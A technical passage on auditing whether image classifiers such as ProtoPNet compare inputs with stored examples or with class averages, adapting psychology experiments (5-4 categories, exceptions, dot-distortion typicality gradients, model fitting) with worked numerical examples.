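Thirty-two volunteers went through the nine training cards up to 16 times. They made an average of 4.9 errors on A1 and 3.3 on A2, as the exemplar model predicts. In the later test they classified A1 correctly 78 per cent of the time and A2 88 per cent, but their ratings, which also took confidence into account, did not differ significantly. Medin and Schaffer then repeated the experiment with schematic faces. People made an average of 5.5 errors on A1 and 4.2 on A2, a difference that was reliable only among the 14 who mastered the task. In the final test people classified each face correctly 97 per cent of the time, but all 14 learners responded faster to A2.

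Most of the evidence therefore comes from errors during learning and from response times, and little from the final choices. Both are hard to use in an audit because a trained network usually classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, and a ProtoPNet takes the same time to process every image. An auditor would have to record errors at intermediate stages of training, or compare how far the correct class's score exceeds the next highest.

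The seven new items distinguish the theories less clearly than one might expect. When Medin and Schaffer fitted the parameters to all 16 cards, the exemplar model's predicted ranking correlated with people's choices at 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the best model that adds up evidence feature by feature, a family that includes prototype models. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Concepts and Categorization*, count at least 30 studies that used the 5-4 structure, with materials from yearbook photographs to rocket ships. Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms, in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, discuss a long dispute over which models fit those data.

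Medin and Schaffer's first experiment made better use of new items. Category A contained 1111, 1010 and 0101, and category B contained 0000, 1011 and 0100. The new items 0111 and 1000 are mirror images, with opposite values on every feature. With prototypes 1111 and 0000, a prototype model must classify 0111 as an A exactly as often as it classifies 1000 as a B, whatever its attention weights. But 0111 is one feature away from two members of A and from no member of B, while 1000 is one feature away from one member of each. With a similarity of 0.30 per mismatch, the exemplar model classifies 0111 as an A 75 per cent of the time and 1000 as a B only 58 per cent of the time. People's ratings differed in this direction for all three mirror-image pairs, both on the same day and a week later.

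This design has two weaknesses that would also affect an audit. A general preference for answering A would produce the same pattern, a problem that the 5-4 structure avoids because A1 and A2 belong to the same category. People also seem to have learned an unintended rule that cards differing only in the position of the shape belong to different categories. This was true of two pairs of cards in the training set. Medin and Schaffer suspected that people applied the rule to the new cards too, and stopped using position as a feature.

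### Category size and stage of training

The 5-4 categories are small and hard to tell apart. Smith and Minda suspected that such categories encourage people to memorise, and that experimenters who fit their models only at the end of training miss what people did earlier. In their first experiment, 32 students sorted 14 nonsense words, seven per category, 28 times. Each category had a six-letter prototype, such as "gafuzi" or "wysero", and every word took each letter from one prototype or the other.

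Half of the students learned linearly separable categories, which a person can sort perfectly by adding up the evidence from each letter. The other half learned categories that no such sum can sort perfectly, because each contained an exception that shared five of its six letters with the other category's prototype. Smith and Minda made the categories equally far apart in both structures. On average, words shared 3.88 letters with words in their own category and 2.12 with words in the other.

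Smith and Minda then fitted both models to each student's answers in blocks of 56 trials. The second experiment extended training from 392 to 560 trials, and the third used only eight four-letter words in two poorly separated categories. The table shows each model's average error, measured as the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed proportions.

| Categories | Stage | Prototype model's error | Exemplar model's error |
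|---|---|---|---|
| Large, separable (first experiment) | first 168 trials | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Large, with exceptions (first experiment) | first 168 trials | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Large, with exceptions (second experiment) | first 168 trials | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Large, separable (second experiment) | last 168 trials | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Large, with exceptions (second experiment) | last 168 trials | 0.65 | 0.30 |
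| Small, separable (third experiment) | last 168 trials | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Small, with exceptions (third experiment) | last 168 trials | 0.73 | 0.13 |

The prototype model's early advantage is about as large as it could be, even though it looks small. When Smith and Minda simulated learners who used only prototypes, the prototype model beat the exemplar model by 0.07. But the advantage was missing for the separable categories in the second experiment, and the prototype model never led with small categories. A fourth experiment, which used drawings of bugs, gave much the same results, although the exemplar model's late lead on the large categories fell just short of significance.

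The exceptions explain most of the change. For more than 200 trials, students put the exceptions in the wrong category about as consistently as they put ordinary words in the right one, although a buzzer followed each error. They later learned the exceptions, and the prototype model cannot reproduce that learning. The exemplar model fit the early answers poorly. With parameters that made it do as badly as the students on the exceptions, it did 19 per cent worse than they did on the prototypes.

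*Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) argues that pure exemplar models can mimic learning that begins with abstraction, so it disputes inferences such as "people first store a summary and later store examples". Smith and Minda's own categories show one way this mimicry could happen. The exemplar model in their main comparison lacked $\gamma$, an exponent that makes answers more decisive. Suppose $\gamma$ is 3 and one mismatch leaves a similarity of 0.60. A model that stores only the 14 words then classifies the prototypes correctly 98 per cent of the time and the exceptions 21 per cent of the time, much like a student early in training. If sensitivity rises until one mismatch leaves a similarity of 0.10, the model classifies the exceptions correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, using the same stored examples.

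*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes a learning system that is based on neither theory but still misclassifies the exceptions at first and learns them later. The course of learning is therefore weak evidence about what a learner stores, but it shows that the better-fitting model can change during training. The better-fitting model can also change with the categories, though Smith and Minda varied the number of features, the number of examples and the separation of the categories together, so their results don't show which of these mattered. An auditor who tests one set of categories at the end of training would see only one of these outcomes, so it makes sense to test several category structures and several checkpoints (saved stages of training).

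### The same method applied to networks

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted the transfer test to networks to separate two tendencies that are easy to confuse. The first, which they call feature-level bias, is to learn some features more easily than others. The second, which they call exemplar bias, as opposed to rule bias, is to use many features where one would do.

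Their illustration uses coloured shapes with invented names. Green things are "daxes", purple things are "feps", and shape is irrelevant. The test item is always a green circle, but learners receive one of three training sets:

| Condition | Training items | What the green circle tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Whether the learner prefers colour or shape |
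| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Whether it has learned colour and can apply it to a new shape |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Whether it ignores shape once colour is enough |

Feature-level bias is the accuracy in the cue-conflict condition minus 0.5. Exemplar bias is the accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus the accuracy under partial exposure. The extra purple circle doesn't change the accuracy of a learner with a colour rule, so its exemplar bias is zero. A learner that compares whole items becomes less likely to call the green circle a dax, because the circle now has the same shape as a fep.

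The word "exemplar" is misleading here, because a prototype model, which compares an item with category averages, makes almost the same predictions. Suppose one mismatch leaves a similarity of 0.30 and training contains equal numbers of daxes and feps. In the zero-shot condition, both models classify the green circle as a dax 77 per cent of the time. Under partial exposure, the figure falls to 61 per cent for the exemplar model and 65 per cent for the prototype model. The test can therefore provide evidence against the hypothesis that a network follows a rule on one feature, but it cannot show whether the network uses stored examples or averages.

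Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measure on simple models whose behaviour they knew, and it ranked them as expected. They then trained a small language network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. The network classified 84 per cent of the test reviews correctly when it had never seen the word in training, but only 30 per cent when it had seen the word only in reviews of the opposite sentiment. Accuracy in the cue-conflict condition was only 20 per cent, so the word was easier to learn than the sentiment, and part of the drop may come from feature-level bias.

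The researchers separated the two tendencies better with photographs of celebrities, using six pairs of attributes and image classifiers of many sizes. Some exemplar bias remained even when the two attributes were equally easy to learn. In one case, a network trained to tell men from women then classified blond men, who were absent from its training photographs. It was right 60 per cent of the time when training included blond women and 75 per cent when it did not.

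Partial exposure creates a correlation of 0.58 between the two features, and the networks may simply be picking that up. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with a different training mix that had the same correlation, and the drop disappeared. This control is weaker than it looks. When the two classes are the same size, only one mix that leaves out the tested combination has a correlation of 0.58, so the second mix must have included examples of that combination, and the network was no longer generalising to something it had never seen.

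Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave the partial-exposure test to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer can learn a category through training, which changes its weights, or from examples in its input, called the context, while its weights stay fixed. Small transformers trained on artificial items always followed the one-feature rule when they had learned the categories in their weights. When the examples were in the context, the same kind of network split its answers evenly between the two labels, as a learner that compares whole items would.

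Scale and training data changed this result. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule even when the examples were in its context, while one with 1 billion hardly did so. Chan and colleagues also made a small transformer follow the rule from context by first training it on sequences that required it. The result therefore varies even within one architecture. It also varies between models that learn in their weights, since the transformers that did so behaved in a rule-like way, in contrast to the image classifiers of Dasgupta and colleagues. An auditor has to test a classifier that receives its comparison cases as input separately from one, like ProtoPNet, that stores them during training.

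Both studies are from 2022, and their results should not be assumed to hold for today's much larger models. More recently, *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) examined both the answers and the internal workings of models that process text and images, to study how they learn whether a new noun is singular or plural. The models generalised by number category rather than noun by noun, and the internal directions that controlled agreement for familiar nouns also controlled it for new ones. This is stronger evidence of a shared abstraction than correct answers alone, because a model might also answer correctly by comparing new nouns with stored ones in a sufficiently flexible way.

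*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) shows why checkpoints matter. Its transformers learned to continue sequences produced by a fixed set of random processes. At each stage of training, the researchers compared the network's predictions with those of four ideal predictors. Two of these memorised the training processes and inferred which one had produced the sequence, while the other two used only frequencies within the sequence. Which predictor the network resembled depended on the number of training processes and the length of training.

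### Building the test for an image classifier

An auditor can apply the same method to an image classifier such as ProtoPNet, but must first decide which network to test. If the auditor trains a fresh copy on invented categories, the results apply to the design and training method, but the deployed network, which was trained on 200 bird species, may behave differently. The auditor can get closer to the deployed network by keeping its feature extractor fixed and training only new prototypes and a new last layer.

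The auditor can also look for natural counterparts of A1 and A2 among the deployed network's photographs, without changing the network. These would be two photographs of the same species that match in their distance from that species' average and in their distance from a rival species' average, but only one would have close neighbours from the rival species. An exemplar model predicts a smaller lead for the photograph with those neighbours, while a model based on averages predicts the same lead for both. Well-matched pairs may be scarce because a photograph surrounded by another species usually also lies close to that species' average.

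#### Choosing the categories

The 5-4 structure is a poor choice for testing a network with a trained last layer. A rule that gives the four features weights of 1, −0.2, 1 and 1, and answers A when the total exceeds 1.5, sorts all nine training items correctly. It stores no examples, yet it gives A2 a total of 2.0 and A1 only 1.8. A higher score for A2 than for A1 is therefore evidence against a model that compares items with two central prototypes, but not against every model that adds up weighted features.

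Smith and Minda's categories with exceptions are more demanding. Category A contains 000000, 100000, 010000, 001000, 000010, 000001 and the exception 111101. Category B contains 111111, 011111, 101111, 110111, 111011, 111110 and the exception 000100. No weighted sum of the features can separate the two categories. The A items 000010 and 111101 differ on every feature, so their totals add up to the sum of all the weights. The same is true of the B items 111011 and 000100. To separate the categories, both A totals would have to be on one side of a threshold and both B totals on the other, which is impossible when the two pairs have the same sum.

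Four new items then give a test on which the theories disagree. Again, one mismatch leaves a similarity of 0.30:

| New item | Position | Exemplar model: chance of answering A | Prototype model: chance of answering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110101 | one feature from A's exception | 43% | 8% |
| 110011 | three features from A's exception | 16% | 8% |
| 001100 | one feature from B's exception | 57% | 92% |
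| 001010 | three features from B's exception | 84% | 92% |

An exemplar memory extends an exception's label to similar items, while a model with one prototype per category ignores the exceptions. Attention weights cannot make the prototype model reproduce the exemplar pattern. A weighted sum favours A more for 110101 than for 110011 only if the fifth feature counts for more than the fourth, but it favours B more for 001100 than for 001010 only if the fourth counts for more than the fifth.

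If a network shows the exemplar pattern in both pairs, we can rule out a weighted sum of the six features and a single central prototype per category. As in the earlier six-item example, several prototypes per category or a change of coordinates in the extractor could still explain the result. A ProtoPNet with the usual ten prototypes per class could store every training item in this structure, so the auditor should use fewer prototypes or many more training items.

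The exceptions provide an additional check on a part-prototype network. Suppose that each stored prototype responds to only one part of the bird, as its displayed case suggests, and always finds its best match on that part. The class score is then a sum with one term per part, so the network cannot sort all 14 birds correctly. If it does, at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Most likely, the patch vectors contain information about several parts, which is possible because each cell of a deep network's grid draws on an area larger than its own square.

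#### Making the images

The auditor needs images of birds whose parts can be changed one at a time, such as drawings or three-dimensional models. Six parts with two versions each (crown colour, bill length, wing bars, breast streaks, tail shape and leg colour, for example) give 64 birds. Each bird should appear in many poses and against many backgrounds, or the network can recognise an exception by an accidental detail of its picture. For the same reason, the auditor should also test the network on new pictures of the trained birds. Artificial birds may also look so unlike the original training photographs that the extractor responds to them abnormally. If the network cannot classify ordinary artificial versions of species it was trained on, the auditor can learn little from its responses to stranger ones.

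The parts should also matter about equally. Smith and Minda had people rate how different the bugs looked when one feature changed, and found no significant difference between the features. The same may not hold for a network, where changing crown colour might move a bird ten times as far in feature space as changing bill length. Measuring these distances shows whether the 64 birds have the intended arrangement. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) describes a check of this kind on creatures that change gradually from one form into another. In an image network's features, similarity to the midpoint of each category was highest at the centre and fell smoothly and symmetrically towards both ends. If the distances are unequal, the auditor can adjust the parts or put the measured distances into both models before computing their predictions.

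#### Checking that the network registers each part

If the extractor does not respond to bill length at all, it gives the same output for two birds that differ only in bill length, and the table's predictions no longer apply. A simple classifier trained on the extractor's output can show whether each part can be recovered from it.

This check can succeed even if the network ignores the part. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used pictures of animals with an extra leg to test models that answer questions about images. The image encoder detected the change, but the language model downstream answered "4 legs" for 99.43 per cent of the five-legged animals. The auditor should therefore also train the network on a simple task in which the part alone determines the label. If the network learns the task, it can use the part. It may still ignore the part when others are available, but that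 is a finding about the network and not a fault in the test, as long as the models compared with the network can give the part a weight of zero.

#### Repeating the test

A network's behaviour can depend on its random starting weights and the order of its training images, so each trained network counts as one participant, however many pictures the auditor shows it. Medin and Schaffer changed which physical feature played each role from one participant to the next, so that an especially noticeable colour would not always favour the same item. The auditor can do the same across training runs. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) took a similar precaution with networks by shuffling the order of nine training items between runs.

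Runs that share a pretrained extractor also share its peculiarities, so thirty of them are less informative than thirty independent networks. Averaging across runs can also mislead. If half of the runs classify 110101 as an A 80 per cent of the time and the other half do so 6 per cent of the time, the average is 43 per cent, exactly what the exemplar model predicts, although no single network behaves that way. Smith and Minda fitted their models to each student separately for this reason, and an auditor should fit them separately to each run and checkpoint. For ProtoPNet, the checkpoints should include the network just before and just after projection, since projection changes what the prototypes contain. If the developer kept only the final weights, this comparison requires retraining.

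## Measuring how responses change with typicality

Tests built on exceptions depend on a few carefully chosen items. Psychologists have also measured the typicality gradient, the curve that shows how responses weaken as items move away from the centre of a category. An exemplar model and a prototype model can agree on the best member of a category but disagree on how quickly responses weaken for the other members, so the shape of the curve may distinguish the models even when they rank the members in the same order.

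### The dot-distortion method

Posner and Keele's experiment with distorted patterns became the model for this kind of measurement. The experimenter places nine dots at random in the middle of a grid to form the prototype, which is the centre of the category. Moving each dot by a random amount gives the other members, and larger moves give patterns further from the prototype. People study only distorted patterns. They then classify the prototype, new patterns with small and large distortions, some of the patterns they studied, and random patterns that belong to no category. The experimenter knows how far each item lies from the prototype, although the learners have not seen the prototype before the test.

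Hintzman lists the usual results. Among new patterns, people classify the prototype best, slightly distorted patterns next and heavily distorted ones worst. They classify patterns they studied better than equally distorted new ones. When they have studied more patterns from a category, they classify its new members better but also put more random patterns into it.

Psychologists call the strong response to the unseen prototype "prototype enhancement". Sometimes people classify the prototype better than the patterns they studied. In the recent study *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, people memorised the habitats of individual animals, each two steps from its category's prototype. They later assigned the unseen prototypes to the right habitat about 12 percentage points more often than the animals they had studied. Their accuracy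 on new animals fell with distance from the prototype.

Many psychologists first took such results as proof that people store an abstract prototype. They argued that people who respond most strongly to a pattern they have never seen must have constructed it from the patterns they did see. But Posner and Keele wrote in their abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reprints with its version of the experiment, that it was unclear whether people abstract the prototype during learning or only when they first see it in the test. In the second case, people might have stored only examples.

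### Why a peak at the centre proves little

Medin and Schaffer's explanation, that remembered examples alone can favour an unseen centre, holds only under some conditions. Suppose two exemplars lie on a line at −1 and +1, so that their average, the prototype, is at 0, and the response to an item is the sum of its similarities to both. If similarity is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is distance, the total is $2e^{-1} = 0.74$ at the centre and $1 + e^{-2} = 1.14$ at either exemplar, so the response is weaker at the centre. If similarity is the bell curve $e^{-0.25d^2}$, the totals are $2e^{-0.25} = 1.56$ and $1 + e^{-1} = 1.37$, so the response peaks at the prototype even though only the two exemplars are stored.

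With two exemplars on a line, exponential similarity never produces a peak at the centre, whatever the sensitivity. But in a space of many dimensions, examples can all lie fairly near the centre and be far from one another. Suppose 40 exemplars lie at distance 1 from the prototype, each in a direction perpendicular to all the others. Any two of them are then $\sqrt{2}$ apart. At a sensitivity of 1, where similarity is $e^{-d}$, the summed similarity is 14.7 at the prototype and 10.5 at a stored exemplar. The total remains higher at the prototype until the sensitivity reaches about 3.4. Above that, it is higher at an exemplar, because the exemplar's similarity to itself, which is always 1, outweighs its greater distance from the other 39. A network that compares vectors of 128 numbers has more than enough dimensions for this arrangement.

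Hintzman's simulation, which stored each example as a separate memory trace, reproduced most of the usual results. Each pattern was a list of 13 features, and he reversed two of them to make a slight distortion and four to make a heavy one. The simulation classified prototypes best and heavily distorted new patterns worst, whether it had stored three, six or nine examples of a category.

Hintzman's model did not reproduce one of Posner and Keele's findings, that people who study more varied patterns are better at classifying heavily distorted new ones. Hintzman suspected that the experiment's design explained the finding. People trained until they reached a fixed standard, so those who studied more varied patterns also got more practice. When Homa and Cultice (1984) held the number of trials constant, people who had studied less varied patterns did better. An auditor who compares networks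 trained on more and less varied categories should likewise give them equal training, even if one ends up less accurate.

Hintzman notes that a stored average, like stored exemplars, can explain the advantage of studied patterns over equally distorted new ones. People can average only the patterns they saw, and that average lies closer to those patterns than to new ones. If five training patterns lie at distance 1 from the original in perpendicular directions, each has a squared distance of 0.8 from their average, while a new pattern at the same distance from the original in another perpendicular direction has a squared distance of 1.2. With 30 training patterns, the figures are 0.97 and 1.03. The centre to use in an audit is therefore the average of the actual training items, even when the auditor knows the pattern that generated them.

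Networks can also recover a centre that they have never seen. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) describes associative-memory networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between units according to their joint activity. The researchers trained one on distorted copies of ten random patterns without telling it which copy came from which pattern. After ten or more copies of each, it could turn a new distorted copy into an almost perfect version of the original. Every training pattern changes the same set of connections, so neither "stored examples" nor "a stored average" obviously describes what the network contains.

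### The shape of the curve

J. David Smith argued in *Exemplar Theory's Predicted Typicality Gradient Can Be Tested and Disconfirmed* (2002) that the exemplar model gets the shape of the gradient wrong. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016) explain the geometry behind this claim in *Categorization*. An item can get arbitrarily close to a prototype, which is a single point, but not to all the exemplars at once, because they surround the centre at a distance. Moving an item the last short step towards the centre therefore hardly brings it closer to the exemplars, so the exemplar model's curve levels off there.

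The example with 40 exemplars shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose a new item moves away from the centre in a direction perpendicular to those of all the exemplars. At distance $t$ from the centre, it is $\sqrt{1+t^2}$ from every exemplar. The table gives each model's similarity, $e^{-d}$, as a percentage of its value at the centre.

| Distance from the centre | Exemplar model | Prototype model |
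|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 61% |
| 1 | 66% | 37% |
| 2 | 29% | 14% |
| 3 | 12% | 5% |

Over the first half step, similarity falls by 39 per cent in the prototype model but by only 11 per cent in the exemplar model. Changing the sensitivity $c$ would not give the two curves the same shape. The logarithm of similarity falls by $ct$ in the prototype model and by $c(\sqrt{1+t^2}-1)$ in the exemplar model, so changing $c$ stretches both curves, but the prototype curve stays straight and the exemplar curve stays flat at the top.

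If similarity follows a bell curve, however, the two models' gradients have the same shape in this example. The exemplar total is $40e^{-c(1+t^2)}$, a constant multiple of the prototype model's $e^{-ct^2}$, and both curves are flat at the top. A steep fall right beside the centre therefore counts against exemplar models with either kind of similarity, as long as no exemplar lies there. A flat top is compatible with an exemplar model, but also with a prototype model that uses bell-shaped similarity.

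In *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* (2002), Smith and Minda checked the geometry against people's similarity ratings for pairs of dot patterns that came from the same original. Comparisons with training patterns around the prototype gave flat gradients and little prototype enhancement, while comparisons with the prototype itself gave steep gradients.

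Smith, Redford and Haas (2008) then measured the gradient in macaques, which learned ten categories of shapes in each of two experiments. Smith and colleagues report that the monkeys accepted the prototypes about as often as possible, and that the prototype model fit their responses very closely at every level of distortion. The exemplar model's curve was too flat and often missed by 10 per cent. Further simulations failed to improve its fit. Smith and colleagues conclude that macaques probably use prototypes in this task, though not necessarily in others.

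### Learning during the test

Safa Zaki and Robert Nosofsky proposed instead that gradients are steep because people keep learning during the test. Smith's case rested on a version of the experiment that Knowlton and Squire designed in 1993 to study people with amnesia. Participants look at 40 heavily distorted patterns for five seconds each, without classifying them. The test then contains the prototype four times, 20 slightly distorted patterns, 20 new heavily distorted ones and 40 random ones. More than half of the category members in the test therefore lie at or near the centre of the category, where people saw no patterns during training. An exemplar memory that also stores the test patterns soon has many exemplars there, and its gradient steepens.

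In 2007 Zaki and Nosofsky tested this idea on 199 students. Fifty took the standard test. For each of the others, a heavily distorted pattern chosen at random took the prototype's role. These students saw that pattern four times, along with 20 slight distortions of it, and the real prototype only once. The table shows how often the students accepted each kind of pattern as a member of the category.

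| Pattern | Standard test | Modified test |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 75% | 58% |
| Slight distortions of the prototype | 64% | 57% |
| New heavy distortions | 57% | 56% |
| Chosen heavy distortion | – | 71% |
| Slight distortions of the chosen pattern | – | 65% |
| Random patterns | 30% | 29% |

Students in the modified test accepted an arbitrarily chosen pattern more often than the prototype, and the gradient around the real prototype almost disappeared. They learned quickly, accepting that pattern 75 per cent of the time within the first ten test trials and the other heavily distorted patterns 62 per cent of the time, though the 75 per cent figure rests on only 60 responses. An exemplar model that also stored the test patterns came within 3 percentage points of every figure in the table. In that fit, a training pattern had only 1.5 per cent of the weight of the immediately preceding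 test pattern.

A prototype theorist can also explain these results by supposing that people form a second prototype around the chosen pattern during the test, as Zaki and Nosofsky acknowledged. Their experiment undermines the inference that a steep gradient reflects a prototype formed during training. The same objection could apply to the macaque results if the animals saw many shapes near the centre during the experiment.

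Zaki and Nosofsky found a second, smaller flaw in 2004. They showed students only blank rectangles but told them that categories of dot patterns had flashed by too quickly to see. The students still rated prototypes as more likely members than heavily distorted patterns, by 3.13 to 2.94 on a five-point scale. A prototype's dots start in the middle of the grid and distortion scatters them, so prototypes are more compact, and people seem to prefer compact patterns. Part of a gradient can therefore come from how the experimenter made the items.

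### Network features and human typicality

Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, used networks to study how people judge typicality. Their data came from an earlier experiment by Günther and colleagues, in which people saw five photographs from one category, such as five dogs, and picked the most and the least typical. The data included one set of photographs for each of 1,500 categories, and 30 to 33 people responded to each set. Inbar and Golan kept the 785 categories in which all five photographs clearly belonged.

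They obtained features for the photographs from five vision transformers trained on different tasks, and combined each set of features with three models of a category. The prototype model placed one bell curve around each category's average, and the exemplar model placed a small bell curve around every example. The third model, a linear decision bound, scored each category with a weighted sum of the features, as the last layer of an ordinary classifier does. Under this model, the best example of a category is an extreme one, because the score keeps rising in the direction of the weights.

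Each of the 15 combinations had to predict which photographs a person would choose as the most and least typical. There are 20 possible pairs, so guessing is right 5 per cent of the time. The best combination, a prototype model on features from a network trained to classify images, was right 15.3 per cent of the time. Its lead over some of the others was not statistically significant. Other people's answers predicted a person's choices 32.75 per cent of the time, which serves as a ceiling, and the best combination reached less than half of that.

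Inbar and Golan tested whether the models were too similar to tell apart by generating artificial answers from each one and trying to predict them with all 15. Only the model that had generated the answers reached the ceiling. The models therefore made different predictions, but none described people's answers well enough to stand out clearly. They suggest using larger data sets and photographs designed to separate the models. Reweighting the features did not improve predictions on new data, perhaps because each category had only one set of five photographs.

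Of these models, the decision-bound model was clearly the most accurate at predicting the correct labels of photographs, although it was not the best at predicting typicality. A network can therefore classify well without reproducing human typicality.

Comparing a network's scores with human ratings of typicality measures only how closely the network resembles people, so it would be a mistake to audit the network this way. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) compared models with human ratings for 27 concepts and found that language models matched the ratings better than vision models did. A language model that works only with words can hardly have matched them by comparing a photograph with an average of other photographs. Conversely, a network might compare photographs with class averages but match the ratings poorly because its features differ from the ones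 people notice.

### Measuring the curve in a network

An audit should take its centre and distances from the network's own feature space, but the choice of layer matters. In an ordinary classifier, a class's score is a weighted sum of the last layer's features, so it can only rise or fall steadily along any straight line through that layer. Because this determines the curve in advance, an auditor has to measure distance in an earlier layer to learn about the network's processing.

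ProtoPNet scores each stored prototype with a known formula, but its designers do not decide in advance how a species' ten prototypes are arranged around the average of its patches. To measure this, the auditor can average the patches that show one part, such as the head, across all the training photographs of a species. The auditor can then place constructed vectors at different distances from that average in the head's cell of an otherwise unchanged photograph, and record how the species' total score changes.

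#### Constructing the items

Very few ordinary photographs lie near the average of their class. If a class varied independently in 128 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, its members would lie about 11.3 from their average, and some 95 per cent of them between 9.9 and 12.7. Real features are correlated, so the distances will vary more, but photographs near the average will still be rare. The exemplar and prototype models also differ most there. In the example with 40 exemplars, the logarithm of similarity falls by 0.12 in the exemplar model and 0.50 in the prototype model between distances 0 and 0.5, but by 0.93 and 1.00 between distances 2 and 3.

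The auditor can instead start at the average feature vector and move outwards in many directions, stopping at, say, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the typical distance of a training item from that average. The auditor then feeds the vectors at these points straight into the later layers. Some may be unlike anything the extractor produces from a real image, so it is worth searching for altered photographs with similar features and checking that the curve looks the same.

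Vectors near an average, or the blurred images that produce them, might score high for a reason unrelated to the category. As a control inspired by Zaki and Nosofsky's blank rectangles, the auditor can run the same items through a copy of the network trained with shuffled labels. Any typicality gradient that remains in the copy comes from the items or the architecture.

#### Freezing the network

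Test items can influence one another even when a network's weights are fixed. Many networks contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales features. If the software is still in training mode, this step uses the other images in the batch, so a batch full of central items can change the response to each of them. The auditor should switch to evaluation mode, present some items both alone and in different batches, and confirm that the scores agree.

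Classifiers that add new cases to their memory, or that receive earlier test items as part of their input, can learn from the test much as Zaki and Nosofsky's students did, so they need a reset after every item. An auditor can check that the reset works by running a version of the 2007 experiment. If repeatedly presenting an arbitrary item and its neighbours raises their scores, the system is still learning from the test.

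#### Recording and comparing the scores

The auditor should record the scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose a class leads its only rival by 10 points at the centre, by 8 a little further out and by 6 further still. The probabilities are 99.995, 99.97 and 99.75 per cent. On a graph, these probabilities look like a flat gradient, which someone might take for evidence of exemplars, although the lead has fallen by 40 per cent. Raw leads are also easy to compare with the psychological models, since the equivalent of a lead under their choice rule is the difference between the two categories' log similarities.

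A class's lead and its own score can have different gradients. Take the earlier classifier that compares squared distances, with A's prototype at 2 and B's at 0, and let these be the class averages. A's own score, $-(x-2)^2$, is highest at its average. Its lead over B, $4x-4$, is 4 at A's average and 16 at $x = 5$, where the item is a much less typical A. A lead that keeps rising past the average is therefore no evidence against a comparison with averages, and the auditor needs both measurements. The rivals predict the following for the class's own score:

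| Hypothesis | Score as items move away from the class average |
|---|---|
| Class average, exponential similarity | Falls at once, in a straight line on a logarithmic scale |
| All training examples | Flat near the average, then falls; may rise again close to a training example |
| Stored prototypes | Falls with distance from the stored prototypes, wherever they lie |
| Weighted sum of features | Rises in some directions and falls in the opposite ones, without a peak |

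These are only outlines, and exact predictions require the coordinates of the training items and stored prototypes. In ProtoPNet, for example, with $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, the similarity score for a stored prototype is 9.2 for a perfect match, 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01 and 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. If a stored prototype lies near the class average, the score will fall steeply around the average, much as the macaques' responses did, even though the prototype is a copy of a single patch. The auditor can read the positions of the prototype and the class average from the network and measure the score along the line between them. If the score is highest at the copied patch and lower at the average, the steep gradient comes from a stored example.

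## Fitting competing models to a network's responses

Each test described so far checks one kind of prediction, such as which of two items gets the higher score. Psychologists more often adjust the parameters of an exemplar model and a prototype model to fit all of a person's answers as closely as possible, then compare the remaining errors. Fitting uses every response, including those that nobody planned as a test. But adjustable parameters can also let a flawed model fit well, and in psychology, which model fits better has changed with the choice of data, parameters and feature space.

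### How a fit is done

For a network, the auditor picks a layer to supply the feature space and records the network's class probabilities for a set of items. A search procedure then finds the parameter values that bring a model's probabilities closest to the network's. With two classes, if the network answers A with probability $p$ and the model with probability $q$, a standard measure of error for that item is

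$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is zero when the two agree and grows quickly when the model assigns high probability to the wrong response. Minimising the total is equivalent to maximising the likelihood, the usual method for fitting models to human data.

The six training items from the first example can illustrate fitting. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. Suppose a network gives the probabilities of A shown in the second column below. The exemplar model keeps its earlier sensitivity, at which one mismatch reduces similarity to 0.30. The prototype model starts with the same sensitivity and then gains adjustable parameters.

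| Item | Network | Exemplar model | Prototype model, same sensitivity | Prototype model, sensitivity fitted | Prototype model, sensitivity and weights fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 90% | 88% | 99% | 82% | 90% |
| 1110 | 80% | 79% | 92% | 68% | 60% |
| 0001 | 60% | 62% | 8% | 32% | 40% |
| 0101 | 60% | 61% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Total error | – | 0.005 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

More than three-quarters of the prototype model's initial error comes from the exception, 0001. When the model's sensitivity can vary, the best-fitting value gives a similarity of 0.69 after one mismatch. This reduces the error on the exception but makes every prediction less confident. With free attention weights, the model can reproduce two of the four answers exactly. It still cannot match the answers for 1110 and 0001. These items have opposite values on every feature, so the model's probabilities for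 them must add up to 100 per cent, whereas the network's add up to 140 per cent.

Fitting has cut the prototype model's error by 85 per cent, although the network has not changed. An item left out of the fit gives a clearer test of the models. For 1011, the fully fitted prototype model gives A a probability of 80 per cent and the exemplar model gives it 58 per cent, so the auditor can run the network on 1011 and see which prediction is closer. Cross-validation does this systematically. The researcher splits the items into, say, five parts, fits each model to four of them, predicts the fifth, and repeats this for each part.

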